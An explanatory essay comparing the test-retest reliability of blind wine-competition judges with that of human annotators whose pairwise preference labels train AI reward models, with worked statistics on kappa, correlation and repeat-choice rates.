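# What blind wine tasting shows about the reliability of human preference labels for training AI

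## How wines are scored and how preference labels are collected

In blind wine tasting, people judge wines without knowing which wine is in the glass. Competitions use it to award medals, and researchers have used it to measure how consistent expert judgment is. Companies that build AI chatbots rely on a similar kind of judgment. They show a person two answers to the same request and record which one the person thinks is better. They then use this recorded choice, called a *preference label*, to train a model. People who are paid to make these choices are called *annotators*.

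In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested judges at the California State Fair by serving them the same wine three times without telling them. Only about one judge in ten kept the scores within a single medal group. If trained tasters often fail to repeat a score, there is some reason for caution about using one person's choice between two chatbot answers as training data. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest published work is *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which examines preference labels in light of sixty years of behavioural and survey research but does not discuss tasting.

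### From the bottle to the medal

In a wine competition, a panel of judges tastes a series of wines, called a *flight*, in one go. *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (Pucilowski, 2019) describes the procedure that the California State Fair used for 25 years to assemble flights, and has since changed. A computer put all the entries of one grape variety, say 250 Chardonnays, into random order, assigned the first twelve to a flight, then shuffled the rest and drew again. At that stage, each wine had only a four-digit number to identify it. Pucilowski reports that flights seldom exceeded 15 wines, but the panels in Hodgson's study received 30 at a time.

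Each panel had three to five judges, who tasted and scored every wine in silence until all of them had finished. They then formed a circle, gave their scores to a clerk in turn, and began the discussion. Judges could now change their scores, but the sheet had to show each wine's score from before and after the discussion. Pucilowski, who ran the competition for 26 years, pressed judges to change their scores. A judge who had given a "silver plus" was expected to raise it to gold automatically if any colleague had given gold, and judges who never changed a score were not invited back. A silver medal may therefore result from one vote each for gold, silver, bronze and no medal. Measuring a single judge requires the score from before the discussion, because the later score also reflects the opinions of the rest of the panel.

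Other competitions combine scoring and discussion differently. At an Ohio contest that Ohio State University described in 2026, judges score each wine individually on a 20-point scale and then agree on a medal through discussion, with gold starting at 17. At the wine magazine Decanter's awards, the panel discusses two or three wines to calibrate its scores before tasting the rest. Under the guidelines of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV, 2025), an intergovernmental body, a jury should have seven members, jurors may not talk to one another before confirming a score, and the organiser averages the results.

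The OIV score sheet for still wines also shows how little separates one medal from the next. It has eleven entries, which add up to a maximum of 100 points. Nine of them are each marked from 6 to 10, so the lowest possible total is 56. Silver begins at 85, gold at 89 and grand gold at 93. If a juror whose total for a wine is 89 had marked it one point lower on four of those nine entries, that total would drop from gold to silver. Losing a fifth point would put it below the silver threshold and out of the medals. Competitions also differ in the share of wines that receive medals. The OIV caps medals at 30 per cent of entries, but judges at the 2026 California State Fair gave them to more than four-fifths of 1,516 wines, according to figures in the Rancho Cordova Independent's *California State Fair Uncorks 2026 Commercial Wine Competition Winners* (2026).

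*Blind* means that the judge sees no *source label*, which is any information about where the wine comes from, such as its producer, price or region. Organisers differ in how much else they conceal. OIV rules require packaging that hides even the shape of the bottle, and bottles must be opened in a separate room that jurors may not enter. Jurors learn the wines' geographic origin at the end of the day. Under the Alameda County Fair's *California Signature Wine Awards 2026 Entry Guidelines* (2026), judges may know the vintage and the grape. According to *IWC judging process*, the International Wine Challenge puts every bottle into an identical coded bag but groups the flights by variety, region, style and vintage, so an experienced panel may have a fair idea of what it is drinking. Pucilowski told judges the grape, and sometimes the vintage or the sugar content, but withheld the price and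 the appellation (the official place of origin) to avoid prejudicing them.

Serving order can bias judges even when the bottle is hidden. They tend to assume that the first wine in a flight cannot be the best. To counter this, Pucilowski returns to the first two wines at the end and treats them as the thirteenth and fourteenth.

### From the prompt to the preference label

Developers use preference labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then have the model write several answers to the same prompt, ask people to compare them, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from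 the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

The annotator's task is short. In the study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side and chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The instructions asked for an overall preference. The letters hide which model wrote each answer, as a coded bag hides a wine's label, provided that nothing else on the screen reveals it.

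Other screens collect preferences differently, and the design affects the data. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models and a simple thumbs up or thumbs down from a research demonstration. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one answer. Developers and the firms that supply annotators also agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders hardly ever see. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for its InstructGPT model, which included pages of guidance on ranking answers, were an early exception. Before training, however, almost everyone reduces the reply to one chosen and one rejected answer, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one.

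The sharpest difference from a wine panel is that most pairs of answers have only one judge. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations for every comparison and kept one of the four at random to simulate typical RLHF data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a study of disagreement, had to discard most of one dataset because most of its comparisons had only one judge each. There are exceptions, such as HelpSteer2, one of the collections examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which has three to five annotators for each of about 12,000 pairs. When several people have judged the same answers, developers combine the judgments in some way before training, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as part of the standard procedure.

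To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B for the same prompt, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1.

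Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will pick A in 73 of 100 choices. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and 88 per cent for A when the difference is 2. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73 per cent. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) expresses the same relation in terms of odds, whose logarithm equals the difference between the scores. In the example, the odds on A are e to the power of 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

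Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and searching for scores that would have made them likely. Each preference label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and the push is stronger when the reward model had given the actual choice a low probability. If annotators had picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons of the same pair, the best fit would be a gap of about 1. With a single label, the formula alone has no best fit, because one vote out of one is 100 per cent, and only an infinite gap would match that. In practice the scores stay finite largely because one network has to score many pairs, and the choices on similar answers push its scores in opposing directions.

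*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual model, in which one answer in a pair is assumed to have a fixed probability of being preferred to the other, and disagreement between people is treated as noise around that value. Lambert doubts this assumption, arguing that preferences drift during labeling and depend on how the screen frames the question. Repeat tests can check at least part of this by showing whether a person's preference between the same two answers changes from one day to another.

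### What the measures measure

*Reliability* is how closely one judge's repeat judgments of the same item match. A teacher is reliable if she marks an essay in May, forgets it, and gives it the same grade in June. Testing reliability in wine or text requires a *replicate*, the same item served or shown again without the judge knowing it is a repeat. *Consensus* is how closely different judges match, as when two teachers give the same essay the same grade. *Validity* is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. A spelling test can produce consistent marks and still be a poor measure of who can write a good story.

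Measurements can have two kinds of error, *random error* and *shared bias*. Suppose ten people with stopwatches time a 100-metre sprint from the finish line. If some press a little early and some a little late, their errors are random, and the average of the ten times will be more accurate than most of the single ones. But if all ten start their watches when they hear the gun rather than when they see the smoke, every time will be too short by about 0.3 seconds, because the sound takes that long to reach them. The average will be too short by the same amount, and adding a hundred more timekeepers who also start on the sound would not reduce this shared bias.

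The simplest measure of how well judgments match is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two judgments are the same. It suits choices between two answers. For scores, researchers often use *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation is unaffected if one juror is harsher than another by a constant amount. If one juror gives three wines 85, 89 and 93 points and another gives them 82, 86 and 90, the correlation is 1. Under the OIV thresholds, however, the first juror's scores earn a silver, a gold and a grand gold, while the second's earn no medal, a silver and a gold.

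Percent agreement can mislead because two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all pairs. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50 per cent and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each picks the left-hand answer 80 per cent of the time, the agreement expected by chance rises to 68 per cent and kappa falls to 0.06. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), where people compared written descriptions of sound recordings, kappa was between 0.40 and 0.45, which the researchers considered acceptable.

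Repeatable judgments can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else, such as emotional support. This annotator will pass any repeat test, but the labels will record the wrong quality. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal the mistake either if they all misread the word the same way.

Inconsistent judgments limit accuracy. If an annotator sees 100 pairs twice and reverses the choice on 20 of them, one of the two choices on each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, assuming that one answer really is better. Average accuracy over the two sessions therefore cannot exceed 90 per cent, even if every unchanged choice was right. For scores, under the standard assumption that a judge's errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root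 of the correlation between the repeats. A judge whose repeats correlate at 0.5 can reach about 0.71 at best. These limits apply whatever causes the inconsistency, and a high repeat rate does not show that the judgments are valid.

### Where developers still use human choices

Much of the training of language models no longer involves an annotator's taste, because a computer can check the results of tasks such as mathematics and programming. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data allowed such a check, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness. It notes that developers often skip preference tuning for checkable reasoning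 and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

AI feedback has also replaced some human labeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that human preference data is expensive, so researchers now prompt language models to compare two answers much as an annotator would. Others reuse an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset for its final training stage, left the dataset's human choices out of that stage, and used only an openly available reward model to score answers. Any errors in such a reward model pass to the new system, and no new annotator sees the answers.

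The large companies still use human preference labels. Anthropic states in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage does not specify how many choices they make or how much weight these carry. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Lambert's plausible explanation is that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check, for instance which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

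Human judgments are also still used for evaluation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) kept human choices out of training but had three non-expert annotators compare anonymised answers in 150 cases as a separate check, alongside four AI judges. Businesses also pay for such comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena, which grew out of a public site for comparing chatbots, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of launching its paid comparison tests for businesses. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preference data remains essential wherever judgments are contested, including in safety and personalisation, and that AI judges inherit the same validity problems.

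## Wine experts scoring the same wine twice

Hodgson, a California winemaker, built his test into the State Fair's ordinary judging. Each year from 2005 to 2008, staff served every panel four wines three times each, pouring all three glasses of a wine from the same bottle. They mixed these glasses in with the regular entries, usually placing all three glasses of a wine in the same flight of 30 so that judges tasted them in one sitting. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, and each produced four *triplicates*, or sets of three scores from one judge for the same wine. Hodgson used the scores judges gave before their panel's discussion.

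These glasses came from the same bottle, which rules out differences between bottles, such as a bad cork. But Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, points out that air, temperature, the taste of the previous wine and a tired palate can still make one pour taste different from the next. Some of the spread in a judge's scores therefore comes from the conditions rather than the judge.

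Judges gave a wine the same score all three times in about 18 per cent of triplicates, mostly for wines they had rejected. One judge in ten kept every wine within a single medal band, while another one in ten gave at least one wine scores ranging from bronze to gold or wider. The rest fell in between. Hodgson's scale ran from 80, for no award, to 100, and the pooled standard deviation was 3.6 points. That is roughly the typical distance between a judge's score for a wine and the same judge's average for it. Two scores from the same judge for one wine typically differ by more, about 5 points (3.6 × √2), because both scores vary independently.

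Hodgson observed that judges are more consistent about what they dislike than about what they like. Some of this consistency is surely real. Bodington (2022), in *The latent distribution of a rating observed*, recalls professional tastings where a wine had turned to vinegar and everyone gave it the lowest possible rating. But the scale also makes judges look more consistent about poor wines. A score of 80 covers everything from vinegar to a wine that just misses a bronze, so a judge can change their mind about how bad a wine is and still give it 80, while a similar change of mind about a good wine would show in the scores.

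Hodgson then used analysis of variance on whole panels to divide the variation in scores among three possible causes: the wine, the judge (some are harsher than others) and the way particular judges react to particular wines. In 30 of 65 panels, only the wine had a detectable effect. In the other 35, scores depended on who was judging as well as on the wine. Entrants cannot choose their panel, and *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) counts the assignment of juries among the risks of entering a competition.

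### One judge's twelve scores

Hodgson printed the individual scores of one panel from 2006, panel Q. Its first judge, J1, gave these scores to the four repeated wines (the letters are added here for convenience):

| Wine | J1's three scores | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 84, 80 | 82.7 | 4 |
| B | 80, 90, 96 | 88.7 | 16 |
| C | 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0 |
| D | 88, 90, 96 | 91.3 | 8 |

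J1 rejected wine B once and gave another pour from the same bottle a gold-medal score. J1 rejected wine C all three times, which is typical of cases where a judge gave a wine the same score each time.

J1's pooled standard deviation is based on how far each score was from the average for that wine. The squared distances add up to 10.7 for wine A, 130.7 for wine B, 0 for wine C and 34.7 for wine D, for a total of 176. Dividing by 8 gives 22. The divisor is 8 because there are 12 scores, minus one for each of the four averages calculated from them. The square root of 22 is about 4.7, which is higher than the pooled figure of 3.6 for all judges, so J1 was less consistent than the judges overall.

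Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from wine B. Without that wine, J1's standard deviation would be 2.7, lower than the pooled figure. With only four wines, one unusual glass can determine how reliable a judge appears.

The same twelve scores also contain some information about the wines. J1's averages run from 80 for wine C to 91.3 for wine D, and every score for D is higher than every score for C. The *intraclass correlation*, a standard estimate of reliability, compares the variation between wines with the variation between pours of the same wine. It is 1 for a judge who always repeats a score and about 0 for one whose scores have nothing to do with the wine. For J1 it is 0.48, although an estimate from four wines is very rough. A judge can therefore give the same wine both a rejection and a gold and still tell better wines from worse ones part of the time.

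### The same wine days later

Hodgson's judges usually tasted the repeated pours of a wine within the same flight. Gawel and Godden (2008) studied longer gaps in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*. Over 15 years, they collected scores from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. The tasters scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh the aspects of a wine as they liked. They knew the course was testing their consistency, but not with which wines.

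Tasters scored the wines again two or three days after the first tasting. On average, a taster's two sets of scores correlated at 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. Even a correlation of 0.45 limits a taster's correlation with true quality to about 0.67, the square root of 0.45. Gawel and Godden found no systematic improvement or decline in consistency over the 15 years.

Tasters' consistency depended on how it was measured. Two-thirds of them had a statistically significant correlation between their two sets of scores for reds, one that chance alone would rarely produce, but only half did for whites. When Gawel and Godden measured how many points separated the two scores for each wine, however, they found most tasters consistent. Tasters also put a wine in the same quality category fairly often. If most wines get between 15 and 18 points out of 20, a taster's two scores for one wine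 will usually be close, even if the taster ranks the wines quite differently from one day to the next.

Gawel and Godden suspect that tasters repeated their scores for reds more closely because they could see the colour. Deep colour often goes with fuller flavour, and it looks the same at each tasting. A judge who relies on colour will therefore score the same wine consistently, whether or not colour is a good guide to that wine's quality.

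The gap of two or three days between tastings may explain part of the inconsistency. Tasters may half-recognise a wine they taste again within the hour, and their standards may shift from one day to the next. Either effect would make scores more consistent within one session than across several days. Hodgson's judges, who tasted the repeats in one session, had the easier test in this respect, but most still could not keep their scores for each of the four wines within one medal band.

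Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, reviewed the studies in which tasters scored the same wine twice and found an average reliability of 0.50. This is well below the averages for six other professions, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

Part of the gap may come from what the professions were judging, because a correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how consistent the judge is. Suppose a judge's scores for any one wine have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, as at the State Fair, and the true merits of the wines also have a standard deviation of 3.6. Half of the variation in the scores then comes from the wines, and repeat scores correlate at 0.50. If the same judge, with the same consistency, tastes wines that differ twice as much, with a standard deviation of 7.2, the correlation rises to 7.2² / (7.2² + 3.6²), or 0.80. Producers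 presumably enter wines they think well of, whereas a doctor may see both healthy and gravely ill patients. Ashton's comparison therefore reflects how hard the items were to tell apart as well as how skilled the professionals were. Bodington notes that researchers have also found this kind of inconsistency in other expert judgments, including physicians' diagnoses, fingerprint identification and criminal sentencing.

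### Whether wine expertise is empty

Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine* (2013) quotes an Observer article saying that Hodgson had repeatedly shown trained, professional palates to be "terrible at judging wine". The wine critic Tim Atkin objected that all the data came from California and that nobody had explained how experienced the judges were. They might have been experienced show judges or sommeliers with a few weeks' practice. Atkin thought Hodgson had shown only what was already known, that some judges are better and more consistent than others.

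Other studies make it unlikely that inexperience is the main explanation for inconsistent scores. Three-quarters of the Australian tasters made wine for a living, and their repeat scores were not very consistent either. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014), a later study of a major competition, found that many of the judges who failed a consistency test had extensive professional experience.

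Experts' scores can still have value, because experts can also distinguish between wines, which is a separate skill from repeating a score. Someone who gives every wine 85 points is perfectly consistent, but their scores don't help a buyer choose. Bodington removed one State Fair judge from the data for the 2022 article because all of that judge's recorded ratings were "Bronze minus". Gawel and Godden checked for the same habit among their tasters by comparing the variation between wines with the variation between repeat scores of the same wine. Most of the consistent tasters had given clearly different scores to different wines rather than bunching their scores together.

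Bodington's studies found that judges repeated their scores more closely than chance would explain, although few did so perfectly. The 2022 article uses triplicates from 72 State Fair judges, who chose among ten ratings (no award, or a minus, plain or plus version of bronze, silver or gold). On average, the ratings a judge gave to the same wine had a standard deviation of 1.3 steps. Picking among the ten ratings at random would give about 2.9. Bodington's earlier study of four tastings, *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), found that about a third of judges were within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds were within two ranks.

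If a step is worth two points, as the even numbers in J1's scores suggest, Bodington's 1.3 steps come to 2.6 points, which looks a little better than Hodgson's 3.6. Part of the difference may come from how the figures were calculated. Hodgson's pooled standard deviation squares the errors before averaging them, which gives extra weight to the least consistent judges, while Bodington's figure is a plain average across judges.

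Picking at random from all ten ratings is also an easy baseline to beat. Judges expect most entries to be decent and may give middle ratings regardless of the wine, which would bring their repeat ratings closer together without any skill. Bodington concedes that this habit may change the standard of randomness that researchers should test against. The evidence that tasters give different wines different scores is therefore more important than how far they beat random picks. Together, the two findings support Bodington's description of wine ratings as uncertain but "not merely random", rather than the newspaper's "terrible".

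Some wines are also harder to rate consistently than others. In Bodington's data, the spread of ratings depended on the wine as well as the judge, so a single error rate for "wine experts" doesn't show how much consistency varies between judges and wines. The same people would appear less consistent in a tasting with more difficult wines.

### Trying to pick out the consistent judges

Hodgson tracked the consistency of 26 judges from one year to another and found a correlation of −0.01, so a judge's consistency in one year did not predict their consistency in the next. He told The Observer that the judges who were consistent one year were "ordinary the next year". These results suggest that a competition would gain little by testing all its judges and inviting back only the reliable ones.

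Luck alone could produce this pattern. Suppose all judges are equally good, and each has a 56 per cent chance of keeping a given wine in the same medal band over three pours. The chance of doing so for all four wines is 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent. One judge in ten would then appear consistent, as happened at the State Fair, and a different tenth would appear consistent the next year. The 10 per cent figure also looks less damning than it sounds, because it is compatible with judges who keep a wine in the same medal band over three tastings slightly more often than not.

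Judges may still differ, however, because with 26 people a measured correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. Four triplicates are also too few to measure one judge well. If errors follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a judge whose long-run standard deviation is exactly 3.6 would get a result between 1.9 and 5.3 in 19 years out of 20. J1's 4.7 is well inside that range, so J1 may have been an average judge in an unlucky year. Halving this uncertainty would take about sixteen triplicates per judge, and few competitions would pour the 48 extra glasses.

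Atkin's interpretation of the results depends on the assumption that some judges are better than others, but the State Fair data are too limited to show even that some judges are more consistent than others.

Several people have proposed formal tests all the same. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, suggested that only judges with a *weighted kappa* of at least 0.7 should count as experts. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a bronze followed by a gold counts no more heavily than a bronze followed by a silver. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. In its simplest version, it is

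weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two ratings) / (average gap expected by chance)

If a judge gives four outcomes (no award, bronze, silver and gold) equally often, two of the judge's ratings picked at random will differ by 1.25 steps on average. To reach Hodgson's threshold of 0.7, the judge's ratings of the same wine can differ by no more than 0.3 × 1.25, or 0.375 steps, on average. The judge could therefore be off by one step on three of every eight wines, repeat the other five ratings exactly, and still qualify. This doesn't seem a severe demand of an expert, but fewer than 30 per cent of the judges met it in either Hodgson's study or Gawel and Godden's.

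Hodgson and Cao designed their 2014 test to account for judges passing by chance. They defined "similar" scores in several ways, each allowing a different number of neighbouring awards, and calculated the probability of a chance pass under each definition. Few judges passed, and Hodgson and Cao concluded that competitions do not provide reliable recommendations of wine quality. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which concerns individual judges, because a panel's combined score can be steadier than its members' scores.

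The State Fair has its own class and test for prospective judges at the University of California, Davis. When Bodington took the test in 2018, candidates had to assess wines blind and match a few wines to the same wines poured again in a different order. With three wines, a candidate who guesses has a one in six chance of getting the order right. The exercise isn't standardised, and it gets easier the more the wines differ. It also tests whether candidates can recognise a wine, whereas a competition needs judges who rate the same wine consistently. A judge could recognise a Chardonnay the second time and still rate it differently.

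In *Rate the Raters* (2021), Bodington assessed judges without extra tastings, by measuring how closely each judge's scores followed those of other judges. The data covered 54 judges and 2,811 wines entered in a commercial competition. Most judges showed a strong positive correlation, but for about a tenth of them, five or six people, Bodington could not tell the ratings from random ones. The method uses everything a judge tastes, but it measures consensus, not reliability. A judge with consistent but unusual taste would also look random, so dropping everyone who looks random could remove independent opinions as well as noise.

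Reliability on one wine may not predict reliability on another. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, Cicchetti (2017) used a blind tasting of two South African varieties to test whether tasters who reliably scored three pours of the same wine also did well on five other wines of that variety, each poured once. They largely did for Sauvignon Blanc, but the link was minimal for Pinotage, a red. If this holds more widely, certifying a taster on one kind of wine is weak evidence that they will be reliable on another.

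Some organisations are now moving from a single entrance test towards continuous checks. The body that certifies Portugal's Vinho Verde wines asked mathematicians at an industrial workshop to improve how it handles its tasters' scores. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026) describes the program they wrote, which tracks how far each taster's scores differ from the panel's median and how well each taster repeats a score. Regular checks like these could in time provide enough repeat scores, which Hodgson's four wines a year could not.

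### What a single score reveals

Outside such experiments, a judge scores a wine only once, so nobody sees how much the score would vary. Researchers often treat that one score as exact. Bodington counted 21 articles in the Journal of Wine Economics between 2017 and 2021 that used wine ratings to help explain something else, and none of them allowed for uncertainty in the ratings.

Bodington (2023), in *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating*, gives a method for estimating how much one score reveals. Before a judge has scored a wine, the method assumes that all ten ratings are equally likely, at 10 per cent each. After n scores, this starting distribution has a weight of 1/(1 + n), and the observed scores have the rest. With a single score of gold minus, the two weights are equal. The probability that the judge would give gold minus is then half of 10 per cent plus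 half of 100 per cent, or 55 per cent, and every other rating has a probability of 5 per cent.

Bodington does not find this last answer very believable, because it makes "no award" as likely as "silver plus" after a gold minus, and real judges tend to give a wine a score close to their earlier one. Adding the known spread of 1.3 steps gives an estimate that peaks around the observed rating. A single score should still move an estimate only part of the way toward that score.

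Bodington tested the method on scores from a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where 15 judges assessed each of two flights. Each flight included one wine served three times, and one judge gave the same wine 70, 80 and 85 points. Bodington checked how well an estimate based on only one of the three scores described all three. Taking the single score at face value produced an average error of 20.0, compared with 4.2 for the new method. The error measure penalises false certainty very heavily, which favours any cautious estimate, but a less severe measure based on squared differences gave a similar result.

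If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a spread of 1.3 steps, a judge rating the same wine again would repeat the exact rating only about one time in five. The second rating would be within one step of the first nearly 60 per cent of the time, and would differ by three steps (a full medal) or more about 17 per cent of the time.

The same assumptions allow a rough conversion of scores into choices between two items, the form that preference labels take. Suppose a judge tastes two wines separately and prefers whichever seems better at the time. If the judge's long-run opinion puts the wines one step apart, as with two neighbouring silvers, the judge will choose the wrong one about 29 per cent of the time. Asked again on another occasion, the judge would contradict the first choice about 41 per cent of the time. For wines a full medal apart, such as a bronze and a silver,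 wrong choices fall to about 5 per cent and contradictions to about 10 per cent. A judge who could compare the glasses side by side might do better.

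## Annotators judging the same pair of answers twice

Researchers who collect human judgments of text seldom ask anyone to judge the same item twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched the main archive of language technology research and found that only 56 of its more than 80,000 papers reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and most of those had people rate the quality of translations. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out how long annotators waited before judging an item again. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, when an annotator may remember the earlier answer.

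Researchers in some other fields report such figures more often. Abercrombie and colleagues mention physiotherapy and speech pathology, and cite Hodgson's State Fair study as an example from economics. Language researchers usually measure how well annotators agree with one another, but they cannot do even that with most preference data, which has only one annotator per pair.

### Ten people and 75 repeated choices

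The closest match to Hodgson's design is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The same AI model wrote both answers, one with access to nine facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. Unlike Hodgson's judges, they presumably knew they had judged these pairs before.

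The annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). When they first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 per cent). When they first called it only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent). The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they built and tested their reward model using only the strong ones.

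With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 57 to 79 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because one or two erratic people among the ten could noticeably shift the total. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. But the difference is plausible, since people should find it easier to repeat a choice when they see a clear difference between the options. The State Fair scores fit this pattern, with far fewer contradictions expected for wines a full medal apart than for neighbouring ones.

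The scale also offered "about the same", and a participant who chose this on the repeat was counted as not having picked the same answer. Some of the 24 misses may therefore be ties rather than reversals, but the published counts do not separate the two. If ties were as common in the repeat test as in the main study, where they made up 18 per cent of judgments, about 13 of the misses would be ties and 11 would be reversals. If participants had been forced to choose in those 13 cases, they would perhaps have picked their original answer again in half of them, which would raise the repeat rate to about 77 per cent.

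Other features of the test probably made the rate higher than it would be in ordinary annotation. Strong preferences made up 61 per cent of the repeated comparisons, but only 43 per cent of the judgments that favoured one answer in the main study (291 of 673). With the main study's mix of strong and slight preferences, the repeat rate would have been about 65 per cent. An AI model had also screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 in which the stored facts made the most difference. Participants were also judging answers to their own questions, some of which mentioned their habits and plans, so they had more to base a preference on than an annotator comparing two similar answers to a stranger's question.

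Annotators can have a repeat rate of 68 per cent when only 20 per cent of their preference labels are wrong. Suppose they have a stable preference for every pair but pick the other answer by mistake in a fixed share of choices, called the *flip rate*. If the flip rate is 20 per cent and the mistakes are independent, both choices follow the stable preference in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pairs, and both go against it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The two choices therefore match in 68 per cent of pairs and differ in the other 32 per cent.

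By the same arithmetic, a model that knew every participant's stable preference could predict about 85 per cent of the strong preferences. The study's reward model predicted 72.8 per cent, which the researchers describe as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9 per cent, but it is further from the best possible score than that comparison suggests. The repeat rate is lower than 85 per cent because a mistake in either of two human choices can make them differ, whereas a perfect model would miss only the mistakes in the choices it was predicting.

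### Putting wine and text on one scale

Wine researchers usually report the correlation between repeat scores, while the memory study reports the share of choices that stayed the same. Nobody appears to have converted one measure into the other for these two kinds of judgment, so the figures below are rough calculations made for this comparison.

Suppose a judge scores two wines on Monday and again on Thursday, and each time prefers the one with the higher score. The judge makes the same choice on both days if the gap between the two scores has the same sign. For two wines chosen at random, Monday's gap and Thursday's gap correlate at r, just as repeat scores for single wines do. The correlation is the same because taking the difference between two scores doubles both the variance from the wines and the variance from the judge's errors, so their proportions do not change.

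If merits and errors both follow bell curves, a circle gives the rest. Each possible combination of Monday's and Thursday's gaps corresponds to an arrow from the centre, and every direction is equally likely. One line through the centre separates the arrows for which the judge prefers the first wine on Monday from those for which the judge prefers the second. Another line does the same for Thursday. The angle between the lines is the one whose cosine is r. The two choices differ only if the arrow falls into one of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover a share of the circle equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the chance of making the same choice twice:

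share of matching choices = 1 − arccos(r)/180° = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The second version measures the angle in radians. If r is 0, the lines are at right angles and the choices match half the time, as they would by chance. If r is 1, the lines coincide and the choices always match. For r = 0.50, the average in Ashton's review of wine studies, the angle is 60 degrees, so the choices differ in one-third of cases and match in 66.7 per cent. The memory study's match rate of 68.0 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54.

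| What people judged | Repeat correlation | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|
| White wines, Australian course | 0.35 | 61% (calculated) |
| Red wines, Australian course | 0.45 | 65% (calculated) |
| Wine, average in Ashton's review | 0.50 | 67% (calculated) |
| AI answers, memory study | 0.54 (calculated) | 68% |
| Six other professions in Ashton's review | 0.70 to 0.91 | 75% to 86% (calculated) |

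The figures of 67 and 68 per cent are close partly by luck. Given the memory study's margin of error alone, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Allowing for ties as above would raise the estimate to about 0.74, within the range of the other professions. Allowing for the screening of pairs would lower it, because the formula assumes random pairs of answers, which would have been harder to tell apart.

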